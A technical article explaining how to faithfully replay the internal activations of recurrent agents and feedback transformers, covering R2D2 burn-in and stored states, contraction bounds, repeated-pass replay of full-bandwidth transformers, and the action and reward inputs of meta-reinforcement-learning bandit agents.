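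$$\Delta Q = \frac{\lVert q(h'_{t+i};\theta_{\text{new}}) - q(h_{t+i};\theta_{\text{new}})\rVert}{\left|\max_{a,j}\, q(h_{t+j};\theta_{\text{new}})_a\right|}.$$

The denominator is the absolute value of the largest Q-value for any action $a$ at any step $j$ of the recording, so the results are comparable between games with large and small rewards.

Both terms in the numerator use the newer weights. Kapturowski and colleagues left out the Q-values that the actor computed with older weights while playing, because training is supposed to change the Q-values and a direct comparison would mix that intended change with the error caused by a bad state. $\Delta Q$ therefore measures how much the current network's Q-values change when it receives one state instead of the other. It does not measure the relative distance between live and replayed activations, and it could be small for two quite different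 states that happen to produce similar Q-values.

The researchers calculated $\Delta Q$ at the first and last steps of the part used for training, on several levels of DMLab, a set of first-person tasks in 3D environments. The zero state gave much larger discrepancies than the stored state. Its discrepancies shrank considerably by the last step, after the network had processed the whole recording, but remained larger than those from the stored state. Some of what the LSTM carried on these levels must therefore have mattered for more than 80 steps.

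Burn-in from a zero state reduced the discrepancy at the first step but made little difference at the last step, by which point a network without burn-in had had about 80 steps to recover. Combining stored states with burn-in gave the smallest discrepancies at the last step. The final version of R2D2 used both, with a burn-in of 40 steps.

Burn-in also improved the agent's scores. The longer sequences alone do not seem to explain this, because training from a zero state on all the steps, including the burn-in steps, worked less well. Kapturowski and colleagues suggest that the first few outputs after a zero start are so inaccurate that training on them damages the network.

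### Cutting the agent's history

A second experiment is closer to an interpretability researcher's situation because the weights were fixed. Kapturowski and colleagues took trained agents and limited them to their last $k$ observations. At every step, the LSTM started from a zero state $k$ steps back and ran forward to the present, which is the same computation as replaying the last $k$ steps from a zero state. They reduced $k$ from the full history to 0 and recorded the agent's score, how often its preferred action matched the unrestricted agent's, and how much its highest Q-value changed.

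"Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning" trains one agent with zero states and one with stored states on each of two tasks. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the screen shows almost everything a player needs. In the water maze, a DMLab task, the agent has to find a hidden platform and then remember its location to find it again.

With a shorter history, the restricted agent preferred the same action as the unrestricted agent less often, and its Q-values moved further. This happened even in Ms. Pac-Man, so the carried state can still matter when the agent sees nearly the whole game. Scores also fell faster for agents trained with stored states than for those trained with zero states.

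Kapturowski and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how the two training methods taught the agents to use memory. An agent trained from zero states repeatedly had to predict rewards without access to anything before the recording, so it had less opportunity to learn to rely on distant events. An agent trained from stored states could use information from much earlier in the game, so losing that information could hurt it more. The scores with full history support this explanation, since the stored-state agent did better in the water maze, where memory is essential, but not in Ms. Pac-Man.

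Part of the stored-state agent's faster decline may also have come from the unfamiliarity of a zero state in the middle of a game. It had met zero states only at the start of games, while the other agent was used to them mid-game. Starting the stored-state agent from a saved state taken from an unrelated game would help to separate this effect from that of the lost information, since such a state is typical but contains the wrong memories.

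In either case, a short replay is more likely to reproduce an agent's activations incorrectly when the agent makes better use of its memory.

### A missing state and changed weights

When a learner replays an old recording, the starting state may be missing or the weights may have changed. Saving the state solves only the first problem. For example, suppose training has changed the one-unit network's weight on its previous state from 0.8 to 0.9, and a researcher wants the unit's value at step 3.

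| How the value at step 3 is computed | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Live run | 0.8 | 2.74 |
| Replay of step 3 from zero | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Replay of step 3 from the saved state, 2.8 | 0.8 | 2.74 |
| Replay of step 3 from the saved state, 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.02 |
| Replay from step 1 | 0.9 | 3.11 |

Replaying from the saved state, 2.8, gives exactly the live value if the network still has the old weight. With the new weight, it gives 3.02, which is neither the live value nor the value the new network would have reached from step 1. The saved state is stale because the old network computed it. Replaying from step 1 with the new weight removes the staleness and correctly shows how the new network would process the old game, but the result, 3.11, is further from the live value than 3.02 is.

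R2D2's stored states were more stale when it trained with fewer actors. Kapturowski and colleagues measured the parameter lag, the number of weight updates between recording a sequence and training on it. The mean lag was 1,500 updates with 256 actors and about 5,500 with 64, because fewer actors took longer to fill the buffer and each recording stayed in use longer. With 64 actors, the Q-value discrepancy was also larger overall, at both the first and last steps. The error therefore depends partly on the training system, and a figure measured with one number of actors may not hold for another.

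R2D2's actors also fetched new weights from the learner every 400 steps, so the weights could change during a single game. An exact replay would have to switch weights at the same steps. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) studies an extreme case, an agent that learns continuously as it acts. To measure staleness, the researchers replayed the current episode from its saved initial state, with the same observations but the latest weights, so only the weight changes could cause a difference. They compared the network's sensitivity, meaning how much its state would change if its weights changed slightly. The sensitivity carried over from earlier steps differed from the recomputed one, and a mathematical correction for the weight changes reduced the gap for both learning algorithms they tested.

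Once training has ended and the weights are frozen, replaying the correct inputs from the start of the episode or from a saved state reproduces the LSTM's activations up to rounding. Replaying from the start of the episode works only if the agent reset its state there. Schlegel and colleagues point out that a continually learning agent may accumulate its entire history in its state unless the state is reset. A log of only the current episode would not capture the effects of earlier episodes on such an agent's state.

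Saving the state takes little storage. An LSTM with 256 units has a state of 512 numbers, or 2,048 bytes at four bytes each. A single grey Atari frame of 84 × 84 pixels takes 7,056 bytes at one byte per pixel. A researcher could therefore save the state at every step in less than a third of the space the frames need, and then start a replay from any step. Each saved state should have a label identifying the weights that produced it.

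### How recurrent agents learn from recordings now

Designers of newer agents still face the same choice of starting state, but the computation required has changed how they make it. Clark, Evers and Hare (2025) calculate in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to Be Slow* that R2D2 must run its image-processing layers 15,360 times for each batch of training data, partly because the burn-in steps need processing too. Their own method, RISE, needs 512 runs.

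In RISE, trainable layers process the current image, while an LSTM receives a summary of each of the last 160 images. ResNet18, an image classifier, produces the summaries. Its weights stay fixed, so each summary stays valid after the system computes and stores it once. The LSTM's own weights continue to change, but running it over 160 short summaries takes little compute. Adding RISE to a strong agent without recurrent memory raised its score across the Atari games by 35.6%. When Clark and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a transformer or with Mamba, a newer recurrent design, scores were slightly lower and training took longer.

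The 160 steps act much like a burn-in. Clark and colleagues also tried adding stored states or 80 more steps of burn-in, and found little effect on scores in five Atari games. Similarly, Schlegel and colleagues found that using gradients to adjust stored states to better suit the current network made little difference compared with using the stale states as they were.

These results are encouraging for training agents, but they don't show that the activations matched, because each agent learned under its own starting method and could adapt to it. Clark and colleagues' five games also come from Atari, where the screen shows most of the information an agent needs. R2D2's largest gains from better starting states were in tasks that require memory.

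Replaying the last 160 summaries reproduces a RISE agent's activations, up to rounding, if the agent restarted its LSTM at every step and processed those same summaries when it acted. If the agent instead carried its LSTM state through the whole game, the replay only approximates its activations.

Another current remedy is to refresh the saved states. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the agent DreamerV3 stores its internal states in the replay buffer and updates them. When the learner replays a recording, it overwrites the old states with newly computed ones. This helps training by keeping the states closer to the current weights, but it erases the states from the live run. A researcher who wants those has to copy them before the learner replays the recording.

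### When burn-in recovers the state

If no saved state exists and the start of the episode is missing, burn-in is the remaining option. In the one-unit network, its effect is easy to calculate. Let $e_t$ be the replayed value minus the live value. Both runs receive the same observations and actions, so those terms cancel when one update is subtracted from the other:

$$e_t = 0.8\,e_{t-1}, \qquad \text{so after } n \text{ steps the error is } 0.8^n \text{ times the starting error.}$$

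The replay that began at step 2 started with an error of size 1, which fell to 0.8 and then 0.64. The error would be 0.107 after 10 steps and 0.00013 after 40, so R2D2's 40-step burn-in would be ample for this network. But if the weight on the previous state were 0.99 instead of 0.8, an error of 1 would still be 0.67 after 40 steps.

The general version of this property is contraction. Miller and Hardt call a recurrent network stable if there is a number $\lambda$ below 1 such that, for any two states $h$ and $h'$ and any input $x$,

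$$\lVert \phi(h,x) - \phi(h',x)\rVert \le \lambda\,\lVert h - h'\rVert,$$

where $\phi$ is the network's update. Every step then reduces the distance between two runs with the same inputs to at most $\lambda$ times what it was, whatever the inputs are. After $n$ steps, at most $\lambda^n$ of the starting error remains.

Miller and Hardt also derive how much history is enough. Suppose each input can add at most $B$ to the size of the state. Then the live state can never be larger than $B/(1-\lambda)$, so a zero start is wrong by at most that amount. To bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, the replay needs

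$$k \ge \log_{1/\lambda}\frac{B}{(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon}$$

steps. If the one-unit network's observations never exceed 2 and its actions never exceed 1, each step adds at most 2.5. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 takes 32 steps with a weight of 0.8, and 1,008 steps with a weight of 0.99. The second network needs more steps both because it forgets more slowly and because it can build up a larger state in the first place.

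People who train recurrent networks on time series also have to choose a burn-in length. In *Tuning the burn-in phase in training recurrent neural networks improves their performance*, Schiller, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) cut long recordings into segments, started the network from a zero state on each segment, and ignored the prediction errors during the burn-in at the start. They show mathematically that the right burn-in length depends on how fast the network forgets. Choosing it well reduced prediction errors by more than 60% in some cases. A burn-in of 40 steps therefore suited R2D2, but another agent may need more or fewer.

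### Checking whether a network forgets its start

A trained network may forget its starting state even if nobody designed it to. Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues tested this in *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026), using a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, that they had trained to correct a mobile robot's estimate of its position. They started two copies in different states, gave both the same inputs and tracked the distance between their states. In 20 trials, the states converged rapidly.

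A researcher can run this test on any recording, but it can give false reassurance. Suppose a unit stores one yes-or-no fact and has the update $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1} + x_t)$. When the input is 0, the unit can hold a value of about 0.995 or −0.995. Copies started at 0.1 and 0.2 both move to 0.995 within a few steps, so they pass the test. If the live unit was at −0.995, both copies are wrong and will stay wrong until an input changes the live unit's value. A copy started at 0 stays at 0. Including saved states from different points in other games among the starting states is safer, because they are more likely to contain different memories.

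*Backward Coherence and Hidden-State Stability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chang, 2026) takes the largest forget-gate value as the contraction factor of an LSTM's cell state. If one gate stays at 1, the corresponding cell entry keeps its starting error indefinitely, and Chang notes that this is common in tasks that require very long memory. Small gate values do not fully guarantee that the error fades, because a wrong state can affect later gate values through the previous output and change how much the network keeps. Miller and Hardt's conditions for a stable LSTM therefore limit the gates' weights as well as the size of the forget gate.

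Those conditions are strict, and enforcing them can make a network worse. Miller and Hardt's stable LSTM predicted music as well as an unrestricted one, but it was worse at predicting the next word of a text, with a perplexity (a measure of error) of 113.2 compared with 95.7 for the unrestricted LSTM. They also found that networks that fail the general condition often behave stably on the inputs they actually receive. The formula can therefore overstate the error for a particular agent, and measuring the error on real recordings is more informative.

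### Good memory makes a bad start last longer

The conflict between memory and burn-in is hard to avoid because the mechanism that preserves a useful fact also preserves a starting error. Kholodniak and Prokhorov (2026), in *Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies*, studied a way to give LSTMs and GRUs longer memories at the start of training. The method assigns each unit a timescale $u$ and sets its gates so that a GRU unit keeps about $1 - 1/(1+u)$ of its state per step. Timescales of 4 and 99 give 0.8 and 0.99, the two values used in the one-unit example.

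The researchers trained 720 networks on two tasks that require long memory. All 360 networks with the longer timescales learned their task within 5,000 updates. With conventional settings, at least one of five runs failed to do so in 53 of the 72 combinations of task, network and other settings. The settings that helped the networks learn would also make a unit take longer to lose a wrong starting value, at least before training changes the gates.

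In one task, the network receives one of eight symbols at the first step, then only zeros, and finally a request to name the symbol, up to 250 steps after it appeared. A replay that begins at step 2 without a saved state receives the same inputs for all eight symbols, so it must compute the same activations for all of them. The live network's activations must differ between symbols, or it couldn't answer. Burn-in of any length therefore can't recover the symbol unless it includes the first step or starts from a state saved after it.

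## The full-bandwidth transformer: hidden states fed back between tokens

A recording that starts mid-game lacks the LSTM's state. A language model with a similar loop can be awkward to replay even from a complete recording. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, August 2026) presents such a model.

An ordinary transformer uses its last layer's output vector to choose the next token and then discards the vector. Each layer reads only its own entries in the KV cache, so the lowest layers receive only the chosen token from the highest layers. The full-bandwidth transformer also sends the last layer's vector back to the bottom of the network with that token. Wang and colleagues call this latent feedback. Their 1-billion-parameter models match or approach ordinary transformers trained on about 1.5 times as much text.

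### How the state enters the next token

Let $e_t$ be the embedding of token $t$, which is the vector that the network looks up for its ID, and let $s_{t-1}$ be the top-layer state at the previous position. The input to the first layer is then

$$u_t = (W^H s_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t).$$

$W^H$ and $W^G$ are matrices fixed by training, and $\sigma$ maps each entry to a value between 0 and 1, so the token acts as a set of gates on the previous state. The same token can therefore produce quite different inputs, depending on that state. If one of its gates is 0.25, the network receives 0.5 when the matching entry of $W^H s_{t-1}$ is 2, and −1 when the entry is −4.

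The full code also rescales the embedding and the fused vector, and a replay has to do the same. Training adds a little random noise to the state, but generation does not, so a replay has no noise to reproduce.

### Why the usual one-pass replay fails

An ordinary transformer can be replayed in one pass because the recorded tokens determine every vector that enters the first layer. In the full-bandwidth transformer, that vector also depends on $s_{t-1}$, which exists only after all 24 layers have processed the previous token. $s_{t-1}$ in turn depends on $s_{t-2}$, and so on back to the prompt. An ordinary pass over the recorded tokens uses plain embeddings instead of the fused vectors from the live run, so the activations are wrong from the first generated token onwards.

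An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests how misleading an ordinary replay could be. They wrote short texts that gave two counts, added some irrelevant lines and ended in a colon. They then trained probes on the activations at the colon to detect whether the counts were equal. At the input to the first layer, the probe was near chance when the colon entered as a plain embedding, because that embedding is the same in every text. The probe scored 99.6% when the colon was fused with the preceding state. A researcher who replayed a feedback run with plain embeddings might therefore conclude that the answer became available several layers later than it did.

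The tokens also do not show where the live run used feedback. Wang and colleagues run the same weights in three modes. "Standard" uses no feedback, "Soft" uses it only for generated tokens, and "Fused" also gives the prompt a second pass with feedback. Runs in different modes could have identical tokens but different activations, so the record must include the mode and where the prompt ended.

As with steering, the record for a multi-turn agent must also show whether the server reused its cache. If the server instead reprocesses the first response as part of the second prompt, a Soft run treats those tokens as plain embeddings.

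### Step by step, from saved states, or by repeated passes

The most direct way to replay a Soft run is to process the prompt in one pass, then take the recorded tokens one at a time, fusing each with the state just computed. This evaluates the same function as the live run and needs no saved states, but it is slow because each step depends on the one before. Wang and colleagues' model generated 209 tokens per second on one GPU. At that speed, replaying 420 tokens would take about two seconds, and 100,000 tokens would take eight minutes. That is practical for a few runs, but a parallel method would be useful for a large collection.

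If the live software saved $s_t$ for every token, a replay can build all the inputs in advance and compute the other layers in one parallel pass. Each state has 1,536 numbers and takes 3,072 bytes at two bytes per number, a twenty-fourth of the space needed for the outputs of all 24 layers. Wang and colleagues' serving software keeps only the latest state of each run, so a logging program would have to copy each state before the next one overwrites it.

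Repeated parallel passes need only the tokens and the end of the prompt. The first pass uses plain embeddings everywhere. Each later pass takes the states from the previous pass, moves them one position to the right, fuses them with the embeddings of the response tokens, and processes the whole sequence again:

$$u_t^{(k)} = (W^H s_{t-1}^{(k-1)}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t) \quad \text{for response tokens},$$

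where $k$ is the number of the pass. Prompt tokens keep their plain embeddings.

### One more exact position per pass

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Latent Feedback*, prove by induction that pass $k$ is exact for the first $k$ tokens when feedback starts at the second token. The argument needs a small change for a Soft run with a plain prompt of $P$ tokens:

- Pass 1 is exact for the whole prompt, because the live run used plain embeddings there too.
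- Suppose pass $k-1$ is exact up to position $P+k-2$. Pass $k$ uses those states one position further on, so its inputs are exact up to position $P+k-1$.
- With causal attention, the activations at these positions depend on no later inputs, so they are exact too.

In a 420-token response, the live run processes the first 419 tokens. Guaranteeing an exact replay of those 419 takes 420 passes. Three passes guarantee only the first two response tokens.

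The activations at later tokens can still be close to the original ones. One example is a model without attention whose hidden state is a single number. Each response token's state is the token's own value plus 0.2 times the previous state. Token 1 is the prompt, and the four tokens have values 1, 2, 1 and 3.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live run | 1 | 2.2 | 1.44 | 3.288 |
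| Pass 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Pass 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Pass 3 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.44 | 3.28 |
| Pass 4 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.44 | 3.288 |

Pass 3 is exact up to token 3 and off by 0.24% at token 4. The error is small because each step multiplies it by the weight, 0.2, so it shrinks as in a burn-in. If the weight were 0.9, pass 3 would give 5.52 at token 4 instead of 6.249, an error of about 12%.

Wang and colleagues found that the states and the loss (the measure of prediction error) in their models settled after about three passes. They suggest this happens because the token embeddings stay the same from pass to pass and because training scored the predictions of every pass, but they write that the exact reason is unclear.

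How quickly the states settle depends on training. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on 200 billion tokens using only one and two passes, its states became unstable in further passes. Using three passes for 3% of the training batches kept another model stable for 1,000 passes. That was not enough at 400 billion tokens, where stability required either a fourth pass in the last stage or three passes throughout the final quarter of training. A number of passes that works for one model may therefore fail for another with the same design.

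In some computations, errors also don't fade. If the feedback carries the parity of a string of bits (whether the number of 1s so far is odd), one wrong state makes every later state wrong. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small feedback models on strings of up to 40 bits, and two versions were then always right on 256-bit strings. Without feedback, accuracy fell to chance. Three passes carry feedback across only two tokens, so they would probably fail to reproduce the states of such a model.

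### The test on four maths solutions

Wang and colleagues tested repeated passes on four solutions to competition-style maths problems from the MATH-500 set. The model had written the solutions, which averaged 420 tokens, in Soft mode with greedy decoding. The researchers rebuilt the KV cache from the tokens and compared it with the live run's cache, leaving out the final token. The errors below are relative distances over the response positions.

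| Replay method | Key error | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| Three passes | 1.17% | 1.22% |
| Four passes | 1.08% | 1.09% |
| One pass with saved hidden states | 0.99% | 0.95% |

With three passes, the replay and the live run ranked the same next token highest at 99.88% of positions. Going from four passes to 32 brought little further improvement.

In the row for saved states, the replay had the right tokens and states, so its error would be zero in exact arithmetic. The remaining error comes from rounding differences between a parallel pass and token-by-token generation in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Wang and colleagues conclude that three or four passes bring the error close to the level that rounding causes anyway.

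Imperfect feedback could contribute more error than the 0.09 percentage points between 0.99% and 1.08%, or none at all. The total of unrelated errors is the square root of the sum of their squares, so a rounding error of 0.99% and a separate error of 0.43% would together give 1.08%. But rounding could also explain the whole gap, because repeated passes feed their own rounded states back into the network, whereas the saved-state replay returns to the live state at every token. Repeating the test in 32-bit arithmetic would help separate the effects of rounding and imperfect feedback.

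Xiong and colleagues ran 32 passes on their own full-bandwidth model and on their alternative design. The losses settled within a few passes, but the states from successive passes kept differing by about 2%. A stable loss therefore does not show that the activations have stopped changing.

The test also used only four solutions, with about 1,676 response positions in total, so 99.88% agreement means roughly two disagreements. All four are maths solutions of moderate length, while an agent's run may include tool results and go on for 100,000 tokens. An average error of 1% is compatible with a much larger error at a particular token or layer, and the test measured keys and values, not the layer outputs that many probes use. The result shows that the method can work well, but it doesn't give an error bound for other runs. Researchers could check a sample of their own runs against a step-by-step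 replay.

### Reusing saved states after the weights change

Wang and colleagues also consider using saved states in reinforcement learning, where the weights may have changed since a run was recorded. To find the probability the new model gives the old tokens, a trainer would have to rebuild the new model's states one token at a time. Wang and colleagues propose using the old model's saved states instead, which takes only one parallel pass.

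Reusing the recorded states introduces a bias whenever the old and new models' states differ. R2D2 also used stale states, but only at the start of each recording, whereas here one would enter at every token. The method also treats the states as constants, so training cannot adjust how earlier tokens shape them. Running several passes with the new weights instead avoids stale states but only approximates the new model's feedback. Wang and colleagues call both ideas "hypothetical only and unverified by experiments".

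In *The Temporal Residual* (November 2026), Cai, Zhu and Arora tested saved states on a different feedback design. They added a second stream of activations to an existing language model, Qwen3.5-4B, and passed this stream from each token to the next. They trained the model with reinforcement learning for 200 steps. With saved states, accuracy on held-out maths problems was still rising at the end. When the trainer instead scored the recorded tokens with three parallel passes, accuracy rose faster for the first 100 steps and then fell from 76% to 13% within 50 steps.

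Cai and colleagues used each batch of runs for only one update, so the saved states always came from the current weights. The experiment therefore supports using saved states when the weights match, but it does not test the biased case, where the runs come from older weights. They say that replay would no longer be exact in that case.

The collapse also shows that a few passes can be a poor substitute for real feedback. This model was trained with two or three passes, and its loss rose when extra passes brought it closer to real generation. Cai and colleagues later trained versions with six passes, and the loss of these versions hardly changed between three passes and eight. Three-pass scoring might have done less harm to these versions, but the researchers did not try it.

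### Other models with feedback between tokens

Zhang and colleagues discuss replay in the most detail. Their model has an encoder that processes known tokens in parallel and a decoder that processes one token at a time, feeding its final state into the next step. Prompt and response tokens go through the same update, so in exact arithmetic, moving the boundary between them does not change the states. The tokens and weights are then enough for a step-by-step replay. To resume from the middle, a researcher would need the encoder and decoder caches, the decoder's last state, the tokens, their positions and the model version. Changing the weights or editing an earlier token invalidates the saved values.

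In Xiong and colleagues' design, each half-layer reads the previous token's outputs from its own level and every level above it, so a one-pass replay would need more than one saved vector per token. Xiong and colleagues examine repeated passes on existing texts, not on recorded runs.

Other papers treat the feedback mainly as an obstacle to parallel training. *T^2MLR* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sends a middle layer's state to an earlier layer at the next token and approximates that state with 16 parallel iterations. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) updates alternating groups of positions, because exact training would have to go through the sequence in order. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) uses two passes for the same reason. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports that two or three passes usually come close to the exact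 states. None of these training methods tests how well a replay matches a live run.

*Feedback Shortcut* (2026) describes a case in which the live run is approximate too. To speed up generation, the software drafts several tokens and checks them together. The check needs hidden states that do not exist yet, so the software predicts them and corrects the predictions in later passes. It can also skip the correction to save time. If it does, an exact step-by-step replay would compute states that the live model never had, and reproducing the live activations would also require the predicted states.

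## A bandit-playing agent that receives its last action and reward

The agent has an ordinary LSTM and starts every episode from the same state, so a complete recording of an episode contains everything needed to replay it. But two of the agent's inputs, the last action and the last reward, are easy to leave out, misalign or replace with values the agent never received.

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained the agent to play two-armed bandits, which are games with two levers, or arms, that each give a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. The agent is tiny by current standards, but researchers still build on the same idea. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026), for example, describes a robot policy that adapts during use from a history of its actions and their outcomes.

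### Learning with fixed weights

Each episode lasts 100 trials. At the start of each episode, the game draws a new payout probability between 0 and 1 for each arm, and the LSTM's state resets to its initial value. On every trial, the 48-unit LSTM receives the last action, the last reward and the trial number, and computes the probability of choosing each arm. There is no screen or other observation.

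The researchers trained the network for 20,000 episodes, froze its weights and tested it on 300 new episodes. The network still learned within each episode which arm gave more reward. It lost less reward to bad choices than two standard bandit algorithms, though more than an optimal method called Gittins indices.

Since the weights were fixed, this learning took place in the LSTM's state. If the agent pulls the left arm at trial 1 and wins, the network receives "left, 1" at trial 2, its state changes, and the probability of pulling left rises. Wang and colleagues call this meta-reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning has produced a network that carries out a second, faster kind of reinforcement learning.

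Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, argue that the state of such an agent acts as a belief, a probability for each task the agent might be facing. To test this, they trained a second agent, resetting its state throughout the game but telling it which task it was facing after its first attempt. It performed much like the original on two small tasks. This supports their account of what the carried state is useful for, but doesn't show how the network encodes the belief.

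For a bandit with independent arms, an optimal agent needs to remember only the number of wins and losses on each arm, as Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) note in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. Their LSTM agents behaved almost identically to optimal ones. The researchers could also translate the LSTM's states into the optimal agent's states fairly accurately, but this is weaker evidence because the translation often worked about as well for untrained networks.

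### What remains without actions and rewards

To check that the reward input mattered, Wang and colleagues removed it and kept the other inputs. Performance fell to chance on every bandit task, which confirms that the agent had no other way to find out which arm was better. The experiment tested the agent's design rather than replay, since the agent was still choosing arms in a live game. Wang and colleagues measured how well it played and didn't compare activations. They don't say whether they retrained the network without the reward input.

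A replay that supplies only observations gives the agent even less information, just the trial number. This runs from 1 to 100 in every episode, so all 300 test episodes would produce the same 100 sets of activations, regardless of which arms the agent originally pulled or what rewards it received. A probe trained on these activations could do no better than chance at identifying which arm the agent had come to prefer.

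The missing information takes only 200 bits per 100-trial episode, with one bit per trial for the action and one for the reward. From these bits, a replay can recompute all 9,600 numbers in the LSTM's cell states and outputs for the episode.

### Four replays of the same run

Suppose the agent wins on the left arm at trials 1 and 2, loses on the right arm at trial 3, and loses on the left arm at trial 4. An ideal agent that counts wins and losses can stand in for the LSTM. If payout probabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this agent estimates an arm's payout probability as (wins + 1)/(pulls + 2). The table gives its counts and estimates just before it chooses at trial 4. The last two rows show two versions of a shifted replay.

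| Inputs in the replay | Left arm, wins–losses | Right arm, wins–losses | Estimates, left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions and rewards | 2–0 | 0–1 | 0.75 / 0.33 |
| Both set to zero | 0–0 | 0–0 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Recorded rewards, newly chosen actions | 0–1 | 2–0 | 0.33 / 0.75 |
| Both one step early | 2–1 | 0–1 | 0.60 / 0.33 |
| Rewards alone one step late | 1–1 | 1–0 | 0.50 / 0.67 |

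The first replay is correct because the same starting state, weights and inputs always give the same states. Mikulik and colleagues relied on this when comparing a trained LSTM with the optimal agent. They recorded the LSTM's actions and rewards and fed them to the optimal agent, because the two agents' states are comparable only if both have received the same history.

Setting both inputs to zero can mislead the agent, because a reward of 0 also means that the last pull lost. If the replay keeps the recorded actions and sets only the rewards to zero, the ideal agent counts two losses on the left and one on the right. Its estimates become 0.25 and 0.33, so it prefers the wrong arm.

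A zero action causes a different problem. These agents receive actions in one-hot form, (1, 0) for left and (0, 1) for right, so (0, 0) stands for neither arm. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) describes the usual convention, in which the previous action is all zeros only at the start of an episode. At trial 50, the LSTM would therefore receive a combination of inputs that never occurred in training. The ideal agent's estimates stay at 0.50, but the LSTM's activations could be quite different from those of an undecided agent.

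In another of Wang and colleagues' bandits, a single reward can identify the best arm. The bandit has eleven arms. One of the first ten, the winning arm, pays 5 and the other nine pay 1, while arm 11 pays a tenth of the winning arm's number, such as 0.2 for arm 2. The trained agent pulls arm 11 first and then goes straight to the winning arm. If a replay keeps the actions but sets the rewards to zero, the agent's inputs at trial 2 are the same for all ten possible winners, and so are its activations. At trial 3, the agent receives the recorded pull of the winning arm as its last action, so its inputs identify the winner one trial later than in the live run.

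According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), many methods leave rewards out of the agent's fast learning when rewards will be unavailable during use. Replaying such an agent doesn't require logged rewards.

Shifted inputs usually come from the way logs are laid out. A row often holds the observation at step $t$, the action the agent then chose, and the reward that followed. Feeding each row to the network as one input puts the action it is about to choose where its last action should be. A probe for the agent's next action would then score very well, but only because the input contained that action.

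Rewards can also shift by one step while the actions stay in place, because papers number rewards differently. Wang and colleagues write the reward for action $a_t$ as $r_t$, while Schlegel and colleagues write it as $r_{t+1}$. If replay code written for the first convention reads a log in the second, it pairs each action with the previous action's reward. In the table, this credits the right arm with a win on the left arm.

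### How a new choice contradicts the recorded outcome

The third replay in the table may seem the most faithful, because the agent acts for itself as it did live. It goes wrong as follows:

- **Trial 1:** The network starts from the correct state and computes the correct probabilities, say 0.5 for each arm. The live run drew left, but the replay draws right. The recording then supplies a reward of 1, which the left arm paid.
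- **Trial 2:** The network receives "right, 1", although nobody had pulled the right arm. Its state now favours right, and the replay draws right again. The recording supplies another 1 from the left arm.
- **Trial 3:** The live agent tried the right arm and lost. The replay tries the left arm and receives that loss.

By trial 4, the ideal agent's estimates are exactly reversed. Every reward was real, but the replay credited each one to the wrong arm.

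The replay goes wrong the first time a resampled action differs from the recorded one. If the action probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, two independent draws agree 82% of the time, and they agree on ten trials in a row only 14% of the time. Using the recorded actions instead of sampling again avoids the problem.

In some environments, the contradiction is visible in a single step. Alver and Precup's second task is a corridor in which the agent receives its own location. If the live agent moved left, the recorded location is one step to the left. If the agent chose right during replay, the network would receive "moved right" together with that location, a combination the corridor could never produce.

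In the bandit, each pair of last action and reward is possible by itself, but a sequence of pairs may not be. Alver and Precup also use a bandit in which one arm always gives a reward and the other never does. Suppose the live agent pulls left twice and is rewarded both times, but the second pull is recorded as right in the replay. Both arms then seem to have given a reward, which is impossible whichever arm is the rewarding one. A belief update would have to divide zero by zero. The LSTM still computes activations, but its training did not determine what they should be.

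A wrong action can also change the activations without making the belief much less accurate. In a two-step game that Wang and colleagues tested, each first action usually leads to one of two states but sometimes to the other, and the chance of reward depends only on the state reached. Once the agent has observed the state, the ideal estimate of which state is more likely to give a reward doesn't depend on the action that led there, but the agent's activations may. In related experiments by Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018), units in a 48-unit LSTM carried information about the last action as well as the last reward.

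### Additive and multiplicative action inputs

The effect of a wrong action depends on how it enters the network. Schlegel and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023, compare two main designs. The additive one, which the one-unit network simplifies, is

$$s_t = \sigma(W^x x_t + W^a a_{t-1} + b),$$

where $x_t$ contains the observation and the previous state, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\sigma$ is a curve such as tanh. If the replay supplies $a'$ instead of $a$, the sum inside the curve shifts by $W^a(a' - a)$. This shift is the same whatever the observation and the previous state are.

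In the multiplicative design, each action has its own weight matrix. With one-hot actions, the update amounts to

$$s_t = \sigma(W_{a_{t-1}} x_t).$$

A wrong action makes the network use the wrong matrix, so the sum changes by $(W_{a'} - W_a)\,x_t$. The error now depends on the observation and on everything the network has carried forward.

In a multiplicative version of the one-unit network, the actions are +1 and −1 and the state is $h_t = 0.8\,a_{t-1}h_{t-1} + o_t$, so the action determines whether the old state keeps its sign. The table shows the result when the observation is 1, the correct action is +1 and the replay supplies −1.

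| Previous state | Additive: correct / wrong | Error | Multiplicative: correct / wrong | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 / 0.5 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 / 0.9 | 1 | 1.4 / 0.6 | 0.8 |
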